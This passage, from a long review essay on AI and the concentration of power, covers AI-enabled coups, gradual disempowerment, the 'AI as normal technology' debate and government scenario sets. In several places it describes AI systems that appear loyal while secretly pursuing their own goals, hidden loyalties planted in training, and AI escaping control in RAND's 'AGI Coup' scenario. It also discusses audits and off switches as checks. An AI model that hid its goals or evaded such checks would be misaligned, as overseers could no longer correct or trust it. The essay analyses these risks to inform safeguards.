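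Project Glasswing largely followed Forethought's advice to share strong cyber capabilities first with those who protect critical systems. Forethought considers it most dangerous for a single actor to have these capabilities, but releasing them to everyone would help criminals and hostile states. It therefore recommends giving several trusted institutions access and letting them monitor one another. Forethought specifically wants AI safety institutes to be among them, so Anthropic's reported decision to leave out the UK institute departed from that advice.

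### Inequality and weakened public understanding

Hadshar has since described how power could become just as concentrated without a coup. Her profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, *Extreme power concentration*, combines deliberate power grabs with two slower processes, economic change and the erosion of people's ability to understand events.

The economic process starts with a fall in the value of human labour. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, so anyone attempting something on that scale has to persuade or pay many people. AI would let the owners of computers get the same work done without them. More income would go to capital and less to wages. If AI companies came to pay most of the taxes, a government would lose its financial reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and content.

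People might not organise against a concentration of power if they couldn't tell it was happening. Hadshar worries about secrecy inside AI companies, events that move too fast for people to follow, and AI advisers whose answers slightly favour the companies that built them. In an interview recorded in December 2025, Qureshi asked why people would trust such advisers. Hadshar replied that people also learned to believe much of what they read on the internet. She thought extreme bias might do less harm than slight bias, because people would stop using the systems. She was more concerned about journalists and judges than about the public, since they check powerful people directly and may need AI to keep up with the volume of information.

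Elections could continue while power narrows. Hadshar described to Qureshi a future United States in which party insiders use biased AI to choose candidates, and voters without jobs elect whoever promises the best state benefits. People accept this because they are getting richer. A small group decides foreign policy and investment, and influences what everyone else believes.

The profile for 80,000 Hours includes an invented timeline. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates AI research, and the US government merges the country's AI projects under a nine-member council on which Apex has three seats. By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes. By 2035 the American economy has tripled in size, which would take growth of about 20 per cent a year. Apex's systems now draft and evaluate most of the council's proposals. The company's executives could seize control openly but do not need to.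 The story depends on rapid growth and on rivals failing to expose the bias in Apex's systems, so it illustrates how the processes might combine and is not a forecast.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose influence without a conspiracy or a sudden jump in what AI can do. They argue that institutions serve people because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because institutions depend on people's work. Companies need people both to make things and to buy them. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of economic output.

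Competition would gradually end this dependence. A company that required human approval for every decision would lose business to one that let AI decide, and a government that relied on human officials might fall behind its rivals. Each replacement could be sensible on its own, but together they would leave the state needing its citizens less for taxes, policing and the administration of justice. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them.

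People could lose influence while becoming richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. If an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while labour's share falls from 60 to 10 per cent, workers' total income rises from 60 to 100. But they account for a much smaller share of spending, so companies pay less attention to what they want. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

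Remedies such as taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income can move the problem elsewhere. Citizens would rely on the state for income, but the state would no longer depend on them, so democratic control would have to survive without the bargaining power that helped to create it.

The three accounts make different predictions:

| Account | What happens | Who gains | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
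| AI-enabled coup | Someone seizes power illegally, or a head of state removes the last limits on the office | One person or a small group | A sudden seizure or a longer executive coup, once AI surpasses experts in the relevant fields |
| Hadshar's combined processes | Elections and courts continue but matter less | The leaders of a few companies and governments | About six years in the invented timeline |
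| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions stop needing people and then stop serving them | Possibly no group of people, as AI systems make more of the decisions | No date, and no sudden advance in AI |

Of the three, gradual disempowerment would be the hardest to notice because no single event marks it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of national income, the amount AI systems spend without supervision and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes. A falling labour share would fit Hadshar's account equally well, so researchers would also have to check whether a few people were still directing the AI.

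### Objections and replies

History offers little support for predictions of military coups in mature democracies. More than 200 coups succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any were in such countries. Davidson accepts this. He told AXRP that American soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, but robots would have that loyalty only if someone designed it into them. This is a good reason not to apply the historical record to a fully automated army, but the record is still relevant while people do most of the fighting. Concern about executive coups has firmer support, because elected leaders such as Venezuela's have carried them out without AI.

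Physical limits matter most in the scenario where a company secretly builds its own robot army. Forethought expects AI and robots to handle both design and manufacture, leaving no workers to raise the alarm. It cites an estimate that running a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour and could eventually cost less than $1. But even cheap robots need metal, electricity and factory space, which suppliers might notice or satellite images might reveal. These limits are less reassuring once an army has automated, because a plotter could take over weapons the state had already bought.

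Laws and procurement rules are also obstacles to an AI-enabled coup. Armed forces test new weapons carefully, and courts can block a president's plans. Forethought replies that a war, or fear of falling behind a rival, could lead a government to skip the tests. Laws also depend on people to enforce them, and the concern is that AI could reduce the number of people needed.

Competition between AI companies would lower the risk of a coup, because rivals could examine one another's systems and no company would be far enough ahead to overpower the rest. However, it would do little to stop a head of state who lawfully commands robots from every supplier. Forethought therefore considers the danger greatest with a single leading project but still serious with several.

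Unreliable AI might deter plotters. The profile for 80,000 Hours points out that people who fear their AI could turn on them will be less willing to use it to seize power, and that institutions will be slower to deploy it. But this protection works only if people can tell that the AI is unreliable. If an AI appeared loyal while pursuing its own goals, its owner might still attempt a coup, and Forethought thinks such a coup could succeed until the AI took power for itself.

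A different objection to the slower accounts is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes disempowerment worse. Societies have usually influenced new technologies through conflict and organised pressure, and Jedlička expects the same with AI. The expectation of powerful AI could cause upheaval before it arrives, just as a false rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank.

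Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance. They think companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and that AI-assisted police could stop protests before they had much effect. The outcome may depend on timing, because workers can win lasting protections by striking while employers still need them, but would achieve much less after automation. Resistance could also leave even fewer people in control if a government responded to public anger by taking over the AI companies.

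### Safeguards

Forethought proposes rules for what AI may do, technical measures to enforce them, and ways to keep several institutions powerful enough to check one another. Each approach has gaps that the others would have to cover.

| Safeguard | What it could prevent | What it would not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Train AI to follow the law | Obedience to a clearly illegal order | Legal steps towards an executive coup |
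| Divide command of military AI among several people | One commander using the whole force | Hacking, hidden loyalties or collusion |
| Buy military AI from several suppliers | One company controlling every weapon | Misuse by a head of state who commands them all |
| Audit models for hidden loyalties | Deployment of a model that serves an executive | Loyalties too subtle for the auditors' tools |
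| Tighten security inside AI companies | Secret changes to a model by one insider | Changes by leaders who can switch off the controls |
| Share the strongest systems with legislators, auditors and other trusted groups | Exclusive access | Misuse or leaks by one of those groups |

Rules are hardest to apply when people disagree about what the law requires, as they would in a constitutional crisis. An AI could defer to a committee, but the committee's members could then seize power by issuing an absurd interpretation. If the AI judged the law itself, someone might find a loophole nobody had foreseen. Forethought recommends testing models on a huge number of awkward cases before deployment.

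Splitting an army's robots among several suppliers can also give less protection than it appears to. If five companies each supply a fifth of the robots, one dishonest company controls 20 per cent, but if all five used the same AI model to design them, a hidden loyalty in that model could spread to the entire force. Even 20 per cent might be too much. Davidson told AXRP that a tenth of the force could be enough if the other nine-tenths did nothing in a crisis. Forethought therefore also suggests a simple off switch, under human control, that does not rely on the AI's own judgement.

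Auditors would need to see a model's internal workings, its training data and ideally the code used to train it. Companies could also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store copies in several places. Checking the fingerprint would reveal later changes to the model, but not a loyalty built in during training, because the recorded version would already contain it.

Some safeguards would move power from one group to another. Hadshar told Qureshi that government oversight of AI companies could prevent an executive from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so. Audits could weaken a check on government if they exposed a way to disable AI systems that a well-meaning company had secretly kept in case a government abused them. Merging all AI projects into one might slow a dangerous race and improve security, but it would leave nobody outside the project with the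 expertise to check it.

A determined leader could remove many of these protections. Forethought replies that most potential plotters are probably opportunists, who would act only if they had an easy chance. Contracts and shared control would also give other powerful people a reason to object. This reply is more convincing about a company executive, whom a government can overrule, than about a president who already controls most of the institutions that might object.

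Most of these measures would do little about gradual disempowerment. An AI that followed every law, had no hidden loyalty and was available to everyone could still make workers and officials unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues propose limiting the influence that AI can accumulate and strengthening human control over important institutions, but they write that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

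## The case that AI will spread as a normal technology

The coup scenarios and the account of gradual disempowerment both start from AI that can do most of what soldiers, officials and workers do. Some researchers accept that AI may become that capable but deny that the danger lies in the transition from narrow to general AI. They think the danger depends more on how people divide AI's work, turn AI into products and build it into institutions.

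### General ability without a general agent

The engineer Eric Drexler made an early version of this case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He called his alternative to AGI "comprehensive AI services". A service does a bounded task on request, such as translating a contract, and then stops. The whole collection would have general ability because some services would specialise in developing new ones. If a hospital needed to read an unfamiliar kind of scan, one service could gather the data, a second could train a model and a third could test it. None of them would need goals of its own or knowledge unrelated to its task.

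Drexler expected AI to speed up AI research, but through many separate tools instead of one agent rewriting itself. Progress could then accelerate, as Good and Yudkowsky predicted, without producing a machine that had interests to protect. People could divide even very ambitious projects among such tools. For a new railway, some tools would propose routes, others would predict costs and look for faults, and a government would choose among the proposals.

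Critics reply that competition would favour agents, as the essayist Gwern Branwen had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A system that acts for itself can decide which data to collect and which experiments to run, and a firm that waits for a person to approve each step may lose to one that doesn't. Breadth can also improve performance, because a system trained on law, medicine and software can apply what it learns in one field to another. Large language models support the point about breadth, since one model now does work that Drexler expected to be spread over dozens of systems. Services also wouldn't prevent a power grab, because someone who controlled enough of them could combine them to seize power.

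Current practice mixes the two designs. In May 2026 Google announced that a few dozen AI agents with specialised roles, including one that watched for cheating, had built an operating system for $916.92. The division of labour resembles Drexler's, though general-purpose AI fills the roles. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that Google's "single prompt" ran to thousands of lines and that Google had not released the code, so nobody could check how much the agents had copied. They still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work alone for very long periods on some kinds of task.

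### From invention to everyday use

The newsletter shares its name with *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed societies profoundly but over decades and under human control. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the word does not mean mundane or predictable.

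*AI as Normal Technology* argues that a new ability affects the economy only after passing through several stages, each with its own speed limit. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides of the same title.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Computing costs, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation, or making products | An AI code editor | Unreliability, and knowledge that nobody has written down |
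| Early adoption | Individuals who make simple apps with AI | Habits, training and routines |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Changes to firms, laws and social norms |

In the second stage, impressive abilities can take a long time to become useful products. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself to play chess better than any human within hours, because it could play millions of games without its losses harming anyone. Self-driving cars learn through a similar loop, in which better software allows more driving and more driving supplies better data, but the process has taken more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Testing can also miss faults. A tool that the health software company Epic sold for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed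 antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

The later stages depend on people changing how they work, which is why electric power took so long to raise productivity in manufacturing. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with a motor until they also rebuilt their factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to require the same kind of trial and error in every industry, and sometimes in every firm.

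Counting users can overstate AI's economic effect. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours and raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. These figures imply that AI made people a quarter more productive during the hours they used it. By the end of 2025, according to the results Todd collected, people did 5.7 per cent of work tasks with AI's help. If tasks and hours are roughly comparable, the same ratio gives a total productivity gain of about 1.4 per cent, which is valuable but far from an industrial revolution.

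Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will ever automate most of the economy at a single moment. When a machine takes over a task, the task becomes cheap, and people move to work that machines can't yet do. The threshold for AGI would therefore keep changing under a definition based on "economically valuable work." They expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it has done it.

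### Why AGI would not be a milestone

*AGI is not a milestone*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in May 2025 in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal because anyone could see whether the bomb exploded, and the bomb affected the war at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people would disagree about whether a company had built AGI, and that its effects would depend on products, laws and institutions that did not yet exist.

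OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard this definition as a category error, because whether AI can do that depends partly on what society allows it to do, which no laboratory test could settle. An AI might know more medicine than any researcher, but it could not replace one if the law prevented it from running trials on patients. On this view, people could identify AGI only in retrospect, once its effects had spread.

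Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a company's declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses. This was wrong about at least one business at the time, because Microsoft's rights under its contract with OpenAI depended on such a declaration. The claim became more accurate in April 2026, when the two companies removed AGI from the contract.

The argument also applies to rivalry between countries. If AI's benefits take decades to spread, a lead of a few months in building models matters little, and the country that uses AI most effectively will gain the most. Narayanan and Kapoor thought in 2025 that America's real advantage over China lay in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training. They follow the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that the ability to spread a general-purpose technology through the economy has mattered more than inventing it. But in Sytsma's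 model, which also includes deployment, wider use can improve the technology, so an early lead may still grow.

The essay makes one large exception, for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without limit. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they could be wrong about it, and that it might cause sudden effects even if most of the economy changed slowly. They want early warning of it, but they don't think a definition of AGI would provide that, because AGI and self-improvement might each exist without the other.

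### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that fears of superintelligence confuse capability with power. Capability is the AI system's own capacity to solve specified tasks correctly. Power is the ability to change the world, which depends on what people allow the system to do. A model that drafts payments for an accountant to approve has little power, but it would have much more if it could send the money itself.

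Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, so they want to make AI safe by limiting its power. Many researchers instead assume that very capable AI will become powerful, and try to make sure that it has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would borrow methods from engineering and computer security, such as giving a system access only to what a task requires, making its actions reversible, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. They do not want a person to approve every action, because the person would soon approve actions without checking them, or the firm would lose business to a less careful one.

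Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of why companies would keep such limits is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise expanded more aggressively and lost its licence, after which its owner decided to close it. However, regulators could see Cruise's accidents and punish the company for them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the same incentives failed with social media, where it is much harder to prove that a product caused a particular harm. The slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be even harder to trace to one product.

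The essay also excludes military AI, which its authors consider important but too secretive and unusual to cover. This greatly limits any reassurance it can offer about the use of AI to seize power. Forethought's most serious scenarios involve a head of state or a company using automated forces. A general might welcome the obedience that makes an AI useful for a coup, and market pressure to avoid embarrassing errors would do little to prevent one.

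### How restrictions could concentrate power

Governments could try to limit who has dangerous AI by licensing developers, banning open-weight models or controlling chips. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation, by analogy with nuclear weapons, and think it would fail. Nuclear programmes need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known and the cost of reaching a given ability keeps falling. To keep the number of developers small, a government would have to monitor more people and restrict more research each year.

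Allowing only a few licensed companies to build advanced AI might create the danger it was meant to prevent. Everyone else would depend on those companies, and a flaw in one model could affect thousands of products. Only the companies' employees would know the models well enough to study their safety. Whoever controlled the licences would gain power too. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the President makes AI safer by closing OpenBrain's rivals but leaves a small committee in control of a superintelligence.

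Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning a society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it, whoever causes it. They would rely on better email filters and browsers to counter AI-written phishing emails, because a model asked for a persuasive message can't distinguish advertising from fraud. They would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks. They also support whistle-blower protection, incident reporting and a free press, which would help even if their view of AI is wrong.

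Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some of their proposals carry a risk. Encouraging competition and open-weight models would spread power if AI is a normal technology, but would make a superintelligence harder to contain. A government can't satisfy both worldviews by compromising between them. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but not their view of the risks. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, he asked whether AI was normal at all and concluded that its dangers could justify extraordinary government action (Thompson, 2026). Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, clarifying that their arguments about the economy and about risk have different foundations.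 Slow diffusion limits AI's effect on jobs, they argued, but a criminal with a capable model does not have to retrain staff or reorganise a company before attacking a hospital. In their view, the danger of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan cite as a precedent software that searches automatically for security flaws. These tools have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained the advantage over attackers because they used the tools too and knew their own systems better. The adjustment was painful, though, and for a time fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to cause similar trouble for schools, hospitals and power grids that have weak defences.

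Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that restricting a model for a short time can help. If open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, a restriction gives defenders only months, but they can use that time to repair their systems, as Anthropic intended when it limited access to Claude Mythos. Resilience is harder to achieve because it requires many agencies to act and spend money. By Kapoor and Narayanan's own account, the US government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing. If governments neglect resilience, restrictions may be their only remaining defence.

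### Testing the prediction of slow change

Employment studies from 2026 fit the expectation of gradual change, with the possible exception of young workers in jobs exposed to AI. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear fall in total staff numbers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring in Canada, where hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. If AI is responsible for the declines, employers may be adapting first by not replacing junior staff, a change that would look gradual in national figures but be abrupt for people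 looking for their first job.

In September 2026 Codreanu and colleagues published *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day. But 41 per cent reported that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 per cent said it had shrunk. AI had made ideas and analysis easier to produce, so the bottleneck moved to testing and checking.

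If a new medicine takes three years to discover and seven to test, using AI to cut discovery to a week would make the whole process only about 1.4 times as fast. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, use drug trials to argue that finding a bottleneck should be the start of an analysis. A government could speed up testing by changing its rules or allowing more computer simulation. The bottlenecks that slow AI down therefore depend partly on policy, and a country determined to remove them might change faster than the history of electricity suggests.

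The growth of AI companies' revenue is harder to reconcile with a technology that spreads slowly. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue grew faster than superforecasters had expected, reaching about 0.1% of world output by July 2026. If it tripled every year, it would reach 10% in just over four years, but at more ordinary growth rates it would take decades. OpenAI's recent figures are mixed. The Next Web (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter*, reported that third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier. Fortune (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, cited The Wall Street Journal as putting annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before.

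Narayanan and Kapoor expected the slowest adoption in work where mistakes are dangerous. Two examples suggest that AI can spread quickly there while people keep making the decisions:

- **Radiology:** in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic used more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and employed 55 per cent more radiologists than when he spoke, as Prospect reported.
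- **Hurricanes:** the US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are now about as good as earlier models' two-day ones, and the centre ranks the model among its best tools.

Hurricane forecasters adopted AI within a few years of its becoming useful, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor found that adoption lagged by decades for software that predicts crime or child abuse. Forecasters can check each prediction against the storm's actual path within days, so they quickly learn whether to trust a new model. A court that relies on software to decide who gets bail can't check its predictions about the people it keeps in jail, because it never learns what they would have done if released.

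Their most precise prediction is that AI will not be able to forecast events such as elections meaningfully better than trained people, especially those working in teams. They think that chance limits how well anyone can predict such events, and that trained people are already close to the limit. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. But Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found a statistical tie between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, compared with about 20 points in spring 2025.

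Narayanan and Kapoor predicted a tie, but a rapidly improving system would also tie before it won. The next few rounds should be more informative. The two made a similar prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, which is harder to test because researchers can't ethically persuade volunteers to seriously harm themselves.

### The reply from the authors of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, answered the original essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It argued that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious users of AI, when the boldest users would determine how fast it spreads. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but its doctors can immediately use a chatbot on their phones. The reply cites studies in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of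 legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. In another survey, 51 per cent of government employees used AI at least several times a week.

These figures show a weakness in the original evidence, which came largely from software that institutions have to buy and install. They don't show that AI now makes the decisions. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan for gaps still chooses the treatment, and usage surveys rarely measure how often the answer changes what the doctor does. But advice that reaches most doctors, lawyers and officials could influence many decisions without any institution's approval. Hadshar's concern about slightly biased AI advisers applies to this kind of use.

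The AI Futures Project also rejects the idea of fixed speed limits. It argues that self-driving cars needed two decades of practice because the software learned inefficiently, since a teenager learns to drive in a few months. If AI learned from fewer examples, the same feedback loop would run faster. This reply works well for driving and other skills that people learn quickly, but less well for drug trials, where even a perfect learner has to wait to see whether patients get better.

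The main disagreement is about who has to adopt AI before it changes the world. In *AI 2027*, the adopters that matter most are AI companies, the government and the armed forces. The companies face little regulation and already know how to use their own models, so they can automate research while the rest of the economy has hardly changed. A superintelligence could then help remove the other bottlenecks. Slow adoption by factories and hospitals would not delay this process. Since both accounts predict modest effects on most jobs until AI research accelerates, the employment figures of 2026 can't show which is right.

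In November 2025 members of the two groups published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). In it, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author expected AI to transform the world radically within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected gradual economic growth. The article nevertheless supports several policies, including independent audits, more transparency from developers and keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own. Both groups also want governments to prevent AI self-improvement that nobody outside the company is monitoring. A government could adopt these measures without first deciding who is right about the pace of change.

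### What would distinguish the two views

Narayanan and Kapoor have since placed more weight on self-improvement as the possible exception. Their 2025 essay claimed economic effects would be slow even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement. He still thought no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. The condition makes the position easier to defend, but it leaves the framework with less guidance to offer about the event that most worries its critics.

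In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan founded a research organisation, STABL, partly to measure progress towards self-improvement. They think most tests exaggerate this progress by using tasks whose answers a computer can check.

Kapoor's team had already tried a test without an answer key. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese-language article, describes how the team gave a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers submitted to a leading AI conference. For each question, the system had six days and $3,000 of computing credit to do its own research and write a paper. The original papers' authors judged the results because they knew the subject better than an overworked reviewer would. They gave the system's two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

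The system did the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments, produced a plausible review of earlier work and caught its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, did not go back when a method failed, and kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant little. It also left much of its time and computing budget unused. Some experts blamed the software around the model, and Kapoor's team is still improving it. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge a system harshly when it works on their own research question.

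*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, autumn 2026) reports a test in which leading models were asked to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, autumn 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents could finish 46 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. AI could therefore do a large share of the short tasks in AI research while it was still poor at whole projects. The AI Futures Project would expect skill at whole projects to follow within a year or two, while Narayanan and Kapoor see a widening gap between the two abilities.

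| Observation | Expected if AI is a normal technology | Expected if *AI 2027* is broadly right | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's work on open-ended research | Useful help that grows gradually | Better than the best researchers, followed by much faster progress | Poor results on whole projects, good results on many short tasks |
| Forecasting world events | Levels off near the best human teams | Pulls far ahead of them | A tie |
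| Decisions in medicine, law and government | People consult AI but keep control | Officials come to defer to AI | Wide consultation, little evidence of deference |
| The economy after AI can do most expert work | Decades of adjustment | Radical change within a few years | Too early to tell |

Open-ended research is the most useful of these to watch, because the two sides disagree about it now and researchers can repeat the tests with every new model. Sarma and colleagues suggest two thresholds at which governments should reconsider any plan that assumes slow progress: AI that completes several-week software projects on its own, and AI that does more than half of AI research. Google's operating system may be an early sign of the first. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development in August.

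Narayanan has also reportedly named a simpler test. According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, he told an interviewer that he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Meta and OpenAI launched such assistants in autumn 2026. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that people in the United States and Canada had set up more than 10 million accounts for Meta's assistant within a month and a half. This is evidence of rapid adoption, but Narayanan's test depends on whether people can leave an assistant to book a trip or pay a bill without checking its work.

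## Scenario sets written for governments

Governments have to plan before anyone knows whether AI will change the world gradually or suddenly. Some planners therefore use scenarios, which are detailed descriptions of possible futures that, unlike forecasts, don't need a probability. *AI 2027* tells one main story with two endings, whereas a scenario set compares several futures so that officials can look for decisions that would work in most of them. In spring 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted a day of scenario exercises with CIGI, a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urged governments to start work immediately on the most challenging futures.

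### Rules for the move from narrow to general AI

The Millennium Project organised a three-phase study around the transition from narrow to general AI. The study defines AGI as general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on novel problems at least as well as people. Given an objective, such a system could search for data, telephone people and rewrite its code to gain a new ability. The study counts chatbots as narrow AI despite their breadth, so its boundary between narrow and general AI depends mostly on autonomy and self-modification. That boundary has since blurred, because AI now leads some of the research on its successors.

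In 2023 The Millennium Project collected the views of 55 AI leaders from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Russia on 22 questions, using interviews, written answers and online statements. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI might be a few years away. The computer scientist Stuart Russell expected the ideas still needed for AGI to take at least a decade to emerge, and perhaps another decade to work at the necessary scale. One of the questions was how treaties could keep power from becoming more centralised.

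In the online survey that followed, participants could read one another's comments and revise their answers. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* reports 335 participants from 65 countries. The project's detailed results, *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), record 338 people who signed in and 229 who answered at least one question.

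Participants rated five ways of governing AGI, and the share who thought each would be highly effective ranged only from 41 to 51 per cent. Some of these plans would distribute power in opposite ways. One would put the most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised centres, with equal access for every country that signed a treaty (42 per cent). Another would let AGI emerge from many developers, with no owner (45 per cent).

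Respondents agreed more about an off switch. When asked to score possible features of a licensing system, 70 per cent gave 9 or 10 out of 10 to a means of turning off an AGI that broke its operating rules, although some warned that attackers could exploit it. Only 49 per cent gave scores that high to a clear distinction between rules for AGI and for narrow AI, even though the study depends on that distinction.

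For the last phase, five authors each wrote a scenario running to 2035: the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel, Bulgaria's AI representative to UNESCO Mariana Todorova, David Wood, José Cordeiro and Jerome Glenn. The scenarios range from failed to successful governance and are in peer review. Because each has a different author, the differences between them may reflect the authors' outlooks as well as the effects of different rules.

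### RAND's eight futures

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), Pavel, Ke and colleagues focus on which countries would gain from AGI. They define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can, and assume that it is possible and will transform the world. They tested draft scenarios in 26 interviews, mainly with AI experts, and chose scenarios for the size of their effects rather than their likelihood.

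| Outcome | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | **Multilateral Coalition of Democracies:** allies adopt AGI quickly and deny rivals the means to build it | **The New '90s:** American companies and their government control the best AGI |
| Its adversaries gain | **Cold War 2:** China reaches rough parity | **Authoritarian Advantage:** China uses AGI for surveillance and influence abroad |
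| Both lose power | **The Wild Frontier:** companies, criminals and political groups all have AGI | **The AGI Coup:** AI systems escape control and work together |
| Development stops or slows | **The Corked Bottle:** an accident leads to a treaty | **Mushroom Cloud Computing:** fear of an American lead brings the risk of war |

Scenarios with several actors can still concentrate power. In Cold War 2, data centres, chips and electricity cost so much that only large companies and states can build AGI, and the United States and China crowd out everyone else. In The Corked Bottle, a treaty keeps AGI from smaller groups while both countries secretly continue work on it. The Wild Frontier is the only one in which models and chips become available to almost anyone, and governments then struggle to cope with everyone who has them.

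In the scenarios where one actor leads, power becomes concentrated for different reasons. The American government takes direct control in The New '90s because it considers AI too dangerous to release widely. In Authoritarian Advantage, China replaces low-skilled workers with loyal machines and uses AI to identify dissidents. Its leaders also get honest advice from AGI, which they rarely get from frightened subordinates. The AGI Coup begins with a few companies dominating the market, but their systems become so essential that nobody can switch them off. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, American control of advanced chips convinces China that it will fall behind permanently.

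Expensive hardware concentrates power on both sides of the table. Events in 2026 partly resemble The Wild Frontier, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and partly resemble Cold War 2, because chips remain scarce.

### How The New '90s reaches American dominance

The title refers to America's position after the Soviet Union collapsed. Each step in the story needs something to be true of AGI.

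| Step | What must be true of AGI |
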